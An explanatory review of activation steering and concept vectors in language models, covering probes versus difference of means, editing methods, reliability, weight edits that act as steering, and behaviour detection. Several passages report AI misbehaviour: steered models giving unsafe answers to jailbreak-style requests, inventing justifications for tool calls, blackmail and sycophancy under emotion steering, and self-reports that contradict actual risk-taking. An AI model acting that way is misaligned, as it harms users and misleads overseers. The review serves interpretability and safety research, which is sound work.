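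Belrose assumes that the model's score, used as a prediction of the researcher's labels, does better than any constant guess. The labels can be noisy, and the model's concept can differ somewhat from the researcher's. The loss function that measures the predictions must be convex and must never decrease when a score moves away from the correct label. Nearly all common loss functions meet both conditions.

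It follows that β · δ must be positive. Otherwise, the positive examples' average score would be no higher than the negative examples'. Replacing each score with its group's average could not increase a convex loss, and neither could moving both averages to a single value between them, since they are tied or in the wrong order. Every example would then have the same score, so a constant guess would do at least as well as the model, which contradicts the assumption.

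Conversely, any β less than 90° from δ satisfies the assumption once it has a suitable scale and offset. For any direction u other than δ, some of these βs are more than 90° from u, and if the model's β is one of them, steering along u would push the model the wrong way. Only δ is within 90° of all of them, so steering along δ has the best worst case.

In the formality example, suppose the later layers compute a formality score using β = (1, 2), so the score partly reflects length. This readout is crude, with an AUROC of 0.67, but better than guessing. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), raises the score by 2. Adding the probe's shift, (1, −1), lowers it by 1, so steering towards formality along the probe's direction would make the later layers treat the message as less formal.

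This guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, which can be tiny if β is nearly at right angles to δ. It also doesn't cover side effects on other behaviour, or later layers that use the concept non-linearly. In my reading of the mathematics, the most important objection is that the worst case includes readouts no plausible model would have.

The later layers are also trained, so they may have learned to discount length as the probe does. If β were (1, −1), a step along the probe's direction would raise the model's score 1.41 times as much as a step of the same size along δ. The case for the difference of means is therefore strongest when researchers know little about how the model uses the concept.

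Im and Li give a different justification for the mean difference. Adding it to every negative example brings those examples closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector would. This justification requires no assumption about later layers, but it relies on similar activations producing similar behaviour.

The difference of means is also the right direction to remove for erasing a concept. Projecting it out of the activations makes the two groups' averages equal. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that no linear predictor can then do better than a constant guess. In the example, this leaves only x₂, which has the same distribution in both groups. Projecting out (1, −1) instead leaves the averages different, and a new linear detector could still reach an AUROC of 0.74.

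### Correcting for covariance

Marks and Tegmark keep δ as the concept's direction but offer a corrected score for classification:

probability = σ(δᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, and the researcher estimates Σ after subtracting each group's average from its examples. This is linear discriminant analysis again, which is equivalent to stretching the activation space until the clouds are round and then projecting onto the difference of means in the stretched space. One calculation provides both δ for steering and a better boundary for detection.

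They apply the correction only when the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, and use plain δ otherwise, because the correction can make results worse on a different dataset. In the example, suppose x₁ and x₂ have the same variances in a new dataset but are no longer correlated. Subtracting x₂ then adds noise, and the AUROC of x₁ − x₂ falls from 0.92 to 0.79, while that of δ stays at 0.84.

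### Too few examples for too many dimensions

So far we have treated δ and Σ as known exactly, but in practice a researcher has to estimate them from examples. When each activation has 1,600 numbers, δ has 1,600 entries to estimate and Σ has nearly 1.3 million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, because the examples do not vary in some directions.

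Logistic regression does not invert Σ, but the same shortage of data affects it. With so many dimensions, some set of weights usually separates the training examples perfectly. Doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so without a penalty there is no finite solution. As training continues, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest margin between the groups. That direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, so replacing a few of them can change it noticeably.

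Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, found perfect separation in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Their method, also called RAPTOR, is logistic regression with a ridge penalty. They choose the penalty's strength separately for each model, layer and concept by trying 100 values on validation data. To test stability, they removed a random 20% of the examples, recomputed the direction, and repeated this 20 times. The typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 with a fixed penalty. The difference of means was more stable than either on average, though less accurate as a detector. The test is fairly lenient because any two of the reduced datasets share about 80% of their examples.

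Gao and colleagues explain the role of the penalty with a mathematical model in which a probe's direction has a part of length a along the true direction and random error of length s at right angles to it. Two probes trained on separate samples then have a cosine similarity of about

a² / (a² + s²)

If a is 2 and s is 1, this is 0.8. The penalty changes the balance between a and s. However, in RAPTOR's model the numbers in the activations are independent and equally variable, so Σ⁻¹δ and δ point the same way. The model therefore accounts for random error in a probe's direction but not for its systematic tilt away from δ. RAPTOR also chooses its penalty for detection accuracy, and that penalty may not be the best for steering.

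To address the instability of probes, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, trained 1,000 of them for each concept, such as "bird". Each probe was trained on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions drawn at random from a larger set. They then computed the mean and variance of each weight, treated the weights as independent, and drew new vectors from within one standard deviation of the mean. They call the result a Gaussian concept subspace, and suggest that a concept may have several facets that one vector cannot capture. But probes trained on different samples would disagree even if the concept had a single direction, so their spread does not by itself show that the concept has several directions. Averaging the probes makes the direction more stable, as Gao and colleagues confirmed, but the averaged direction is still a filter.

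### What experiments should find

If real activations behave roughly like these clouds, a well-regularised probe should detect a concept better than the difference of means on data similar to its training data. This advantage should shrink when there are very few training examples, and could reverse on data where features unrelated to the concept are correlated differently than in training. The difference of means should usually be better for steering, especially when the angle between the two directions is large. A stronger regularisation penalty should make the probe's direction better for steering.

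The prediction about steering is less certain because it depends on the later layers. To test the explanation, one can multiply a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations, which converts them into a pattern. If probes steer badly because they are filters, the converted vector should work about as well as the difference of means. If the original weights steer better, the later layers probably discount unrelated variation in much the same way as the probe.

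## How does adding a concept vector change what a model does, and how reliably?

Adding a multiple of the concept vector to the activations is the most common way to steer a model. Researchers also remove the vector's direction from the activations or set the component along it to a fixed value. The same vector can have quite different effects depending on which edit they use.

### Adding, projecting out and clamping

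Take sentiment as an example. Suppose that activations have two numbers, and that they average (2, 1) on negative film reviews and (6, 4) on positive ones. The concept vector v is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the same direction with length 1 is u = (0.8, 0.6). The component of an activation h along this direction is u · h, which is 2.2 for the average negative review and 7.2 for the average positive one. The three edits are:

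- adding: h → h + αv
- projecting out: h → h − (u · h)u
- clamping: h → h + (c − u · h)u

Here α is the steering coefficient and c is the target value for the component of h along u. Each edit changes only this component. The table shows its value for a harsh review and a glowing one.

| Edit | Harsh review | Glowing review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 8 |
| Adding v with α = 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Projecting out | 0 | 0 |
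| Clamping to c = 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Adding the vector preserves the difference between the two reviews' components, while the other edits erase it. Projecting out is the same as clamping with c = 0, and a component of zero isn't necessarily neutral. In this example the midpoint between the groups is 4.7, so projecting out leaves both reviews with a lower component than the average negative review. Someone who wants neutral text should clamp to 4.7 instead. Projecting out is more useful for testing whether a model needs a direction, and it is a standard edit in research on refusal.

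A more general version of projecting out subtracts k times the component:

h → h − k(u · h)u

Setting k = 1 removes the component, k = 2 reverses its sign, and a larger k reverses and amplifies it. Unlike adding αv, which shifts every activation by the same amount, this edit makes the largest changes to activations that already lie furthest along u.

### Choosing a coefficient

When v has not been normalised, α has a natural scale, because a coefficient of 1 moves the average negative example to the average positive one. Examples that start out more positive end up past that point. The average positive review, for instance, moves from 7.2 to 12.2, beyond most real reviews. The same thing happens while a model is writing. After it has produced a few cheerful words, its next activation is already fairly positive before the edit, so adding v pushes it past the positive average.

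A coefficient of 1 is therefore only a starting point. Im and Li, for example, tried six values from 0.5 to 3 on a validation set and kept the best.

For small coefficients, the effect is roughly proportional to α. If g is the gradient of some output score, such as the score of the word "wonderful", with respect to the activation, then

change in score ≈ α(g · v)

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for the part of a steering vector that makes a model less safe. They searched at coefficients of ±0.5 or ±0.25, where the effects of different parts of the vector are easier to tell apart.

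The approximation fails for larger coefficients, partly because transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them. Suppose an activation has length 10, and v has length 5 and is at right angles to it. With α = 1, the sum has length 11.2, so after rescaling the original content keeps 89% of its strength. With α = 4 it keeps 45%, and with α = 10 it keeps 20%. That content includes the topic, the grammar and information from earlier in the text. The later layers were also trained on ordinary activations, so there is no reason to expect them to produce sensible output from activations far outside that range. This is why a moderate coefficient can make a review more positive, while a very large one produces repetition or nonsense.

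Adding the same vector at different strengths can have different kinds of effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. Hewitt used gradient descent to optimise the vectors for this behaviour, so they don't show that a difference of means usually acts this way. But they show that later layers can respond to one direction in very non-linear ways, so researchers should test the coefficient they intend to use instead of extrapolating from a smaller one.

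### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2

Much of the early evidence for steering came from contrastive activation addition, which averages activation differences over hundreds of multiple-choice pairs. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues reported that it changed the behaviour of Llama 2's chat models in both multiple-choice and open-ended answers. It also had an effect on top of system prompts and fine-tuning, and reduced the models' general ability only slightly.

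Im and Li later tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter chat model with seven behaviours, adding every vector at layer 13. The table gives the share of two-choice questions on which the steered model picked the answer that shows the behaviour. It compares vectors computed as the difference of means with vectors computed as the first principal component of the same differences.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | Principal component |
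| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting correction | 90% | 68% |
| Refusal | 90% | 64% |
| Claiming self-awareness | 80% | 32% |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74% | 48% |
| Survival instinct | 64% | 58% |
| Choosing one box in Newcomb's problem | 64% | 48% |
| Seeking wealth | 62% | 56% |

Scores vary widely across behaviours, even though Im and Li chose the best coefficient for each one. Every score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 test questions per behaviour. If so, a score of 64% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the three lowest scores are not clearly different from guessing.

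The principal component probably did badly because Im and Li used the textbook version, which removes what the pairs have in common. In their plot for accepting correction, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component, which fits this explanation.

### Why the same vector fails on some inputs

A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still fail on many inputs. If it raises a score by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average effect is +0.8. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore measured the effect on each input separately. They applied contrastive activation addition to a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model on 40 datasets. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers at several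 steering coefficients and fitted a straight line to the gap against the coefficient. A positive slope means the vector shifts the model towards the intended answer on that question, and a negative slope means it shifts the model away from it.

The slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and for some behaviours close to half were negative. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features, such as which letter marked the target answer. A vector that contains a little of the difference between "A" and "B" helps when the target answer is A and hurts when it is B. Many vectors still worked when Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt, but several did not.

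Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training examples that predict how well steering works. They built vectors using seven kinds of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied greatly and often shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on individual inputs. No kind was clearly best, although their vectors often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the activation differences within pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated.

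Agreement between pairs should matter because the concept vector is the average of their differences. If each difference is scaled to length 1, and the average cosine similarity between two of them is c, then with many pairs the concept vector has length √c. Its average cosine similarity with a single pair's difference is also √c. When c is 0.5, both are 0.71, so the vector describes a typical pair fairly well. When c is 0.04, both are only 0.2, so the vector describes hardly any of the pairs well, and some may point the opposite way.

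Separation matters for a related reason. If the two groups' averages are only one standard deviation apart, about 16% of negative examples already lie beyond the positive average. The model evidently still produces the negative behaviour there, so moving other examples to that position may not change much. If the averages are three standard deviations apart, only about 0.1% of negative examples lie that far along the vector. In Im and Li's plot for accepting correction, one of the two behaviours with the highest score, the difference of means clearly separates the groups. Both properties are easy to check before steering because checking them requires only the stored activations.

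Neither check shows whether the examples isolate the right concept. *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5's attempt to improve the visual maths of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that accepts images as well as text. About two-thirds of the model's replies hit a 256-token limit, so Claude built a "be concise" direction from long replies and shortened versions of them. The short versions also left out reasoning, and steering along the direction cut accuracy on practice problems from 26.6% to 14.1%. Claude then corrected the examples and made the edit apply only in some contexts, which raised accuracy on held-out practice problems by 4.3 points. On a separate, harder test, however, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1%, because the vector shortened replies to problems that needed longer reasoning.

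### Side effects on safety

A vector that changes the intended behaviour can also change others. Li and Kasneci studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, using difference-of-means vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and claiming self-awareness. They chose these behaviours because these were the easiest to steer, so the results may not apply to vectors with weaker effects. They gave the steered models harmful requests, both plainly worded and in six forms designed to get around refusals. The table shows the average share of requests that received an unsafe answer with a coefficient of 1.

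| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Steering raised the rate by 10 to 18 points on average. For plainly worded requests, it rose by only about one point in the Qwen models, but by 8 points in Llama. A quick check with ordinary harmful requests could therefore miss most of the loss of safety. Reversing the vector made the Qwen models safer on most kinds of request, but steering Llama in either direction could make it less safe.

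The problem arises partly because all these vectors overlap with the usual refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from each vector undid only 13% of the average increase in Qwen2.5-7B and 15% in Llama, but 45% in Qwen2.5-14B.

Li and Kasneci instead used gradient descent to learn a direction r of length 1 and removed it from the steering vector:

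v → v − (r · v)r

Li and Kasneci trained the correction to make models refuse harmful requests, with two constraints that kept the original steering effect and limited refusals of harmless requests. This brought the unsafe rate below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and within a point of it in Llama. The corrected vectors had, on average, 105% of the original effect on behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the steered models refused at most 3.2 points more often than their unsteered versions. The correction also worked on three kinds of attack not used in training, so it seems to address something that different attacks share.

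Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. However, removing only a harmful part should return the rate to its unsteered level, and in some results it fell below that. This means that the corrected vector itself pushes the model towards refusal, which the training objective explicitly rewards. Without the constraints, steering Llama towards accepting correction increased refusals of harmless requests by 50 points and weakened the intended behaviour. The correction is still useful in practice, but it needs training even though the original vector did not.

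### The weight edit that was steering

In a widely read blog post from November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths by editing its weights without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues called this natively reading and writing a network's weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that Astra had not worked from the raw weights alone, since it could write Python programs and run the model on up to 50 batches of text. ZhiW showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering.

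Because of the looping described earlier, 93% of the unedited model's answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that Astra's direction for looping, u, is an ordinary difference of means between four looping texts and four productive versions of the same reasoning. The means are taken over every token at one layer, and the difference is scaled to length 1.

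Astra then used u to change the weights of two MLPs, in layers 15 and 19. An MLP's last step multiplies a list of internal values, a₁, a₂ and so on, by a matrix whose columns are w₁, w₂ and so on. What it adds to the residual stream is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

In each of the two layers, Astra chose the 64 columns that contributed most to looping and changed each one to

w → w − 6(u · w)u

Let m be the part of the MLP's output that comes from these 64 columns. Every term in m changes in the same way, so the edited columns contribute

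m − 6(u · m)u

The edited MLP therefore adds what the original would have added, plus −6(u · m) times u. Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without editing the weights, would give the same result apart from rounding. The edit thus steers along a fixed direction with a coefficient of −6(u · m), which changes from token to token. It is the k = 6 case of the general formula above, applied to m instead of the whole activation. If the 64 columns would have added 0.1 along the looping direction, they now add −0.5.

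The varying coefficient makes the edit stronger when the model is looping. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) measured how much the chosen columns originally contributed along u. In layer 15, the average was 0.098 in looping answers and 0.063 in finished ones, so the edit pushes back by about 0.59 in looping answers and still by about 0.38 in finished ones. ZhiW improved the edit by keeping Astra's direction and training a separate vector that sets the strength of the push at each token.

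Astra's tests show that stronger edits can have larger effects. According to Barry, the model solved about 9% of a batch of practice problems before any edit. Applying the edit to every column in the two layers raised this to 33% at strength k = 1, 43% at k = 2 and 48% at k = 3, while a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version, with k = 6 on only 64 columns per layer, reached 55%. *Keel* (2026), a later project in which a frontier model edited the weights of a vision-language model, found a similar pattern. Removing a repetition direction reduced the share of answers cut off while repeating from 25.0% to 13.3%, and reversing the direction reduced it to 7.1%.

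However, making an edit stronger can reduce accuracy. Syed combined Astra's edit with a second edit, found by gradient descent, that makes the model finish sooner. At full strength, the second edit almost eliminated unfinished answers, but the typical answer shrank from 23,000 tokens to about 1,100, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.7%. At half strength, answers were still long enough for the model to reason, and accuracy was 62.2%, compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit alone.

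ZhiW found that artificial texts gave a better direction than Qwen's real answers, probably because other things change along with looping in the real answers. In those answers, looping starts late, after thousands of tokens, and probably more often on problems the model finds hard. Subtracting average activations on productive passages from those on looping passages therefore also captures the difference between late and early text, and perhaps between hard and easy problems. Steering against that vector would affect other behaviour as well as looping. One of the AI editors in *Keel* used real answers but controlled for this by accounting for the changes that also occur during long, correct reasoning.

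The size of the advantage depends on the rest of the method. Barry built a direction from the model's own answers, using a simple repetition detector to label tokens, and solved an optimisation problem to choose how strongly to push at each token. It scored 47.8% on MATH-500 with this direction and 51.7% with Astra's. Barry's procedure pushed strongly on looping tokens and very little on productive ones, which may have limited the damage from a less precise direction.

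There are also reasons to be cautious about the headline score. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once at each budget, and that the edited model scored just 14.1% with 25 batches instead of 50. The starting score was also unusually low. Syed found that the unedited Qwen scores 41.0% with its extended reasoning turned off, so most of the gain recovers an ability the model already had. Astra raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

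## How do concept vectors measure a behaviour and show where it arises?

A concept vector can give a score for a behaviour at every token, even before the model has started its reply. To make the scores comparable across layers and models, a researcher can measure them against ordinary text:

score = (u · h − b) / s

Here u is the concept vector scaled to length 1, h is the activation at one token, and b and s are the mean and standard deviation of the projections on neutral text. Suppose u represents hostility and the neutral text is ordinary customer-service replies, whose projections average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A token with a projection of 10 then scores (10 − 4) / 2 = 3.

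To score a whole reply, its token scores must be combined into a single number, such as their average or maximum. If a polite reply of 100 tokens contains a five-token insult that scores 6 on each token while everything else scores 0, the average is only 0.3 but the maximum is 6. The maximum reveals the insult, but it also tends to rise with length. If neutral scores follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of neutral tokens score above 3, so a neutral reply of 500 tokens would contain at least one such token about half the time, assuming that tokens vary independently. Neighbouring tokens are in fact similar, which makes false alarms rarer. Setting the threshold using whole replies of realistic length is therefore safer, for example at the level that only 1% of harmless replies exceed.

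Even at that threshold, most flags can be false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are hostile and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the harmless replies, which is 999, so only about 8% of the flagged replies are hostile. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is.

The choice of comparison text also affects what the vector represents. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) discusses a pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues computed in 25 open models. When they subtracted a control group that included frightening and unpleasant situations, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. With a neutral baseline, the similarities were 0.58 and 0.77. Pain looks distinct from general distress in the first version largely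 because the subtraction removed what they share.

### Predicting traits with persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply projection scores to character traits such as sycophancy. To find a trait's vector, they instruct a model to show the trait in some replies and its opposite in others, average the activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Before the model starts replying to a new prompt, they can project the activation at the prompt's last token onto this vector to predict how strongly the reply will show the trait.

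The same vector can flag training data that might change a model's character. The quantity to compute is

average projection of the replies in the dataset − average projection of the model's own replies to the same prompts

If the dataset's replies average 5 on a sycophancy vector and the model's own replies average 2, training on the dataset would probably make the model more sycophantic. The model's own average is needed because some prompts lead any model to give flattering replies, so a dataset could otherwise look dangerous just because of the questions it contains.

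Both uses assume that the vector represents the trait itself and not just the instruction to show it.

### Finding where a decision arises

To locate a behaviour, researchers compute a score at many layers and token positions and look for where it separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information that layer 10 writes may still be readable at layer 20. The earliest layer where the score separates the examples well is therefore a better guide to where the information arises than the layer where it separates them best.

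A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both always higher for complaints than for compliments, and the later layers use only the second. A detector based on the first number has an AUROC of 1.0, but changing that number has no effect on the reply. Researchers therefore also steer along the direction, often at a different layer from the one where detection works best. They compare the effect with that of steering along an unrelated direction at similar strength, since any large edit can disrupt a model.

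In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) followed both steps to study when a reasoning model decides to call a tool. A reasoning model writes out intermediate text to work through a problem before it answers, and a tool is an external function it can call, such as a weather service. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which some requests need a tool and others don't. They recorded activations at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the final decision, and at roughly every fourth layer. For each combination of position and layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether the model would call a tool.

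Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1.0 by the end. The early predictions matched the final ones more than 80% of the time.

A probe could reach these scores without detecting any decision, because in some requests no available tool fits the task and the probe could be detecting that mismatch. The researchers therefore computed the difference between the mean activations, taken just before the reasoning, for requests that led to a tool call and requests that did not. They added this vector to make calls more likely or subtracted it to make them less likely. The table shows how often the model switched its decision at the strongest setting, out of 100 held-out requests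 in each case.

| Model | Benchmark | From calling to not calling | From not calling to calling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector for the unrelated choice between true and false statements changed none of the decisions, so the switches are unlikely to have come from general disruption.

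In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how steering changed the written reasoning. For Qwen on When2Call, they agreed on a category for 58 of the cases where steering switched the model to calling a tool. In 53 of these, the steered model justified the call with invented facts or intentions that the request did not support. In the other five, it acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it.

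The experiment is weaker evidence about when the model decides. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it while the model read the prompt and throughout its reply, including when it made the final decision. The switches therefore show that the direction affects tool calls, but not that the early activation determines them. A better test would edit only the activation at the last token of the prompt. The edits may also have been very large. Taken literally, the paper's formula with a coefficient of 12 moves an activation by 12 times the gap between the two groups' averages. The strongest setting for GLM on BFCL was 30.

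### Emotion vectors and a baseline made of words

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Barenholtz describes the method, Claude wrote stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories, from the 50th token onwards, minus the average over the other emotions' stories. The researchers then projected out the directions that accounted for half the variance in neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of variation unrelated to emotion.

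According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), related emotions had similar vectors, and the main axes of variation roughly matched how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. The model also represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences and its rates of misaligned behaviour, including blackmail and sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues call these representations "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything.

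Barenholtz tested how much of the vectors' ability to detect emotions could come from vocabulary alone. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written under the same instructions. He averaged static word vectors, which ignore context, over each story. He then computed difference-of-means vectors from these averages, as Anthropic had from its model's activations, and tested them on stories about new topics.

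The word averages separated each emotion from the other 11 with a mean AUROC of 0.84–0.88. They picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even a vector made only from the emotion's name had an AUROC of 0.75–0.80. With the word "desperate" banned, a story about a desperate man may still contain plenty of clues, such as his arrest, his lost job and the wife who left him.

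A high score on new stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents emotions as more than lists of associated words. Barenholtz's result doesn't show that Claude's vectors capture only word associations, because he could not run the comparison on Claude's own stories. Word averages can't provide the evidence that comes from steering, or from tests by Sofroniew and colleagues that change one quantity in a scenario and keep the wording almost the same.

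In the same comparison for pain, word averages separated painful situations from the main controls with an AUROC of 0.85–0.88, not far below the 0.91–1.00 of the 25 language models. They were much worse at separating pain from intensely positive experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66–0.71, while every language model's direction distinguished the two.

A baseline like this also helps show where a behaviour arises. Barenholtz trained regressions to predict the latitude of places from Llama-2-7B's activations on their names. The model's input embeddings (its starting values for each token), averaged over each name, explained 53% of the variance, while activations at layer 24 explained 88%. Only the 35-point improvement needs to be explained by what the layers compute. Barenholtz found that most of the advantage over static word vectors came from identifying the right country rather than from finer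 geographic detail.

### A score that depends on the dataset

A vector can also measure a behaviour well on one dataset and badly on another. Ribeiro and colleagues used their vectors for program correctness to choose the correct program from four candidates, where random choice would be right 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, the best method was a difference of means averaged over the tokens of the response. With a vector built from other tasks in the same benchmark, this method was right 71–77% of the time across the four models.

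Accuracy fell when the examples came from other sources. For Mistral-7B, it was 73.5% with examples from BigCodeBench, 36.3% with examples from MBPP+, another set of programming tasks, and 24.6% with tasks written by a language model. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 16.3% with the model-written tasks. That is below chance, so the vector tended to give higher scores to wrong programs.

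Changing the prompt also had a large effect. The 71–77% accuracy came from showing the model only the task and the program, both when building the vector and when scoring programs. When the researchers kept that vector but added an instruction to the scoring prompt to consider how correct the code was, accuracy fell to 50–58%.

On HumanEval, a benchmark of simpler Python problems, vectors transferred much better. With the last token's activation, OpenCoder-8B's vectors scored 65.4% using HumanEval's own examples, 71.0% using MBPP+ and 70.5% using the model-written tasks. Across all the methods and models, the benchmark alone explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, but interactions between the benchmark and other choices explained about 47%. Neither benchmark was much harder overall, but different methods worked better on each. Anyone using such a score therefore needs some labelled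 examples from the setting where they will use it.

### What a model reports and what it does

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that steering a model with a trait vector and asking it to describe itself can be a badly misleading way to check the vector. They steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effects on both behaviour and self-report. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon, with larger gains but a growing risk of loss. They measured self-report with the BFI-44, a questionnaire on general personality, and DOSPERT, which asks about willingness to take specific risks.

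The researchers built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families. The table gives each family's median effect, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. They counted an effect as clear if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on gambling | Effect on questionnaires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
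| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take or avoid risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of people or personalities had a clear effect on the model's self-reports in 31 of 40 tests, but no clear effect on its behaviour in any of 40 tests. One method for making these vectors applied the persona-vector recipe to the description "risk-seeking and bold". The model described itself as a risk-taker but did not gamble more. Increasing the vectors' strength did not change this pattern.

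Vectors from the model's own choices did the reverse, but they don't seem to capture a general preference for risk either. A vector from one gambling task kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other, so it may represent something as narrow as turning over more cards.

The vectors from task instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report, but an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also cues the model to choose large quantities. Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for such cues and removed them from both sets of vectors. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, and this remaining effect was no longer clearly different from that of random vectors. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

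The directions that change behaviour and those that change self-report were nearly at right angles. Removing one group's directions from the other group's vectors left 92–102% of those vectors' effects. When the researchers added one vector of each kind, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved oppositely in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. A steered model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

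These results come from small models and artificial gambles, with answers read from token probabilities instead of free-form text. The gap may be narrower for a trait like sycophancy, which consists largely of what a model says in conversation. Still, the results show that a persona vector needs testing on the behaviour of interest, because a vector might pass a questionnaire test yet have no effect on what the model does.

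### Concept injection

In most studies where a model reports on its own state, researchers don't independently know what that state is. Concept injection avoids this problem by adding a known vector to the model's activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on several Claude models. The prompt explained that the researcher might inject a "thought", then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. Lindsey computed vectors for 50 words with the "one word minus many others" recipe described earlier.

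Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, so naming the concept is not enough to show introspection. Lindsey therefore required the model to report that a concept had been injected before it named the concept. This ruled out cases where the model could infer the injection from its own earlier words.

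Lindsey also tested whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer yes. Adding them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no did not increase yes answers. In another test, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

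Random vectors also led the model to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, although they had to be much longer than the concept vectors. A model can therefore sometimes detect that its activations are unusual even when the injected vector represents no meaningful concept.

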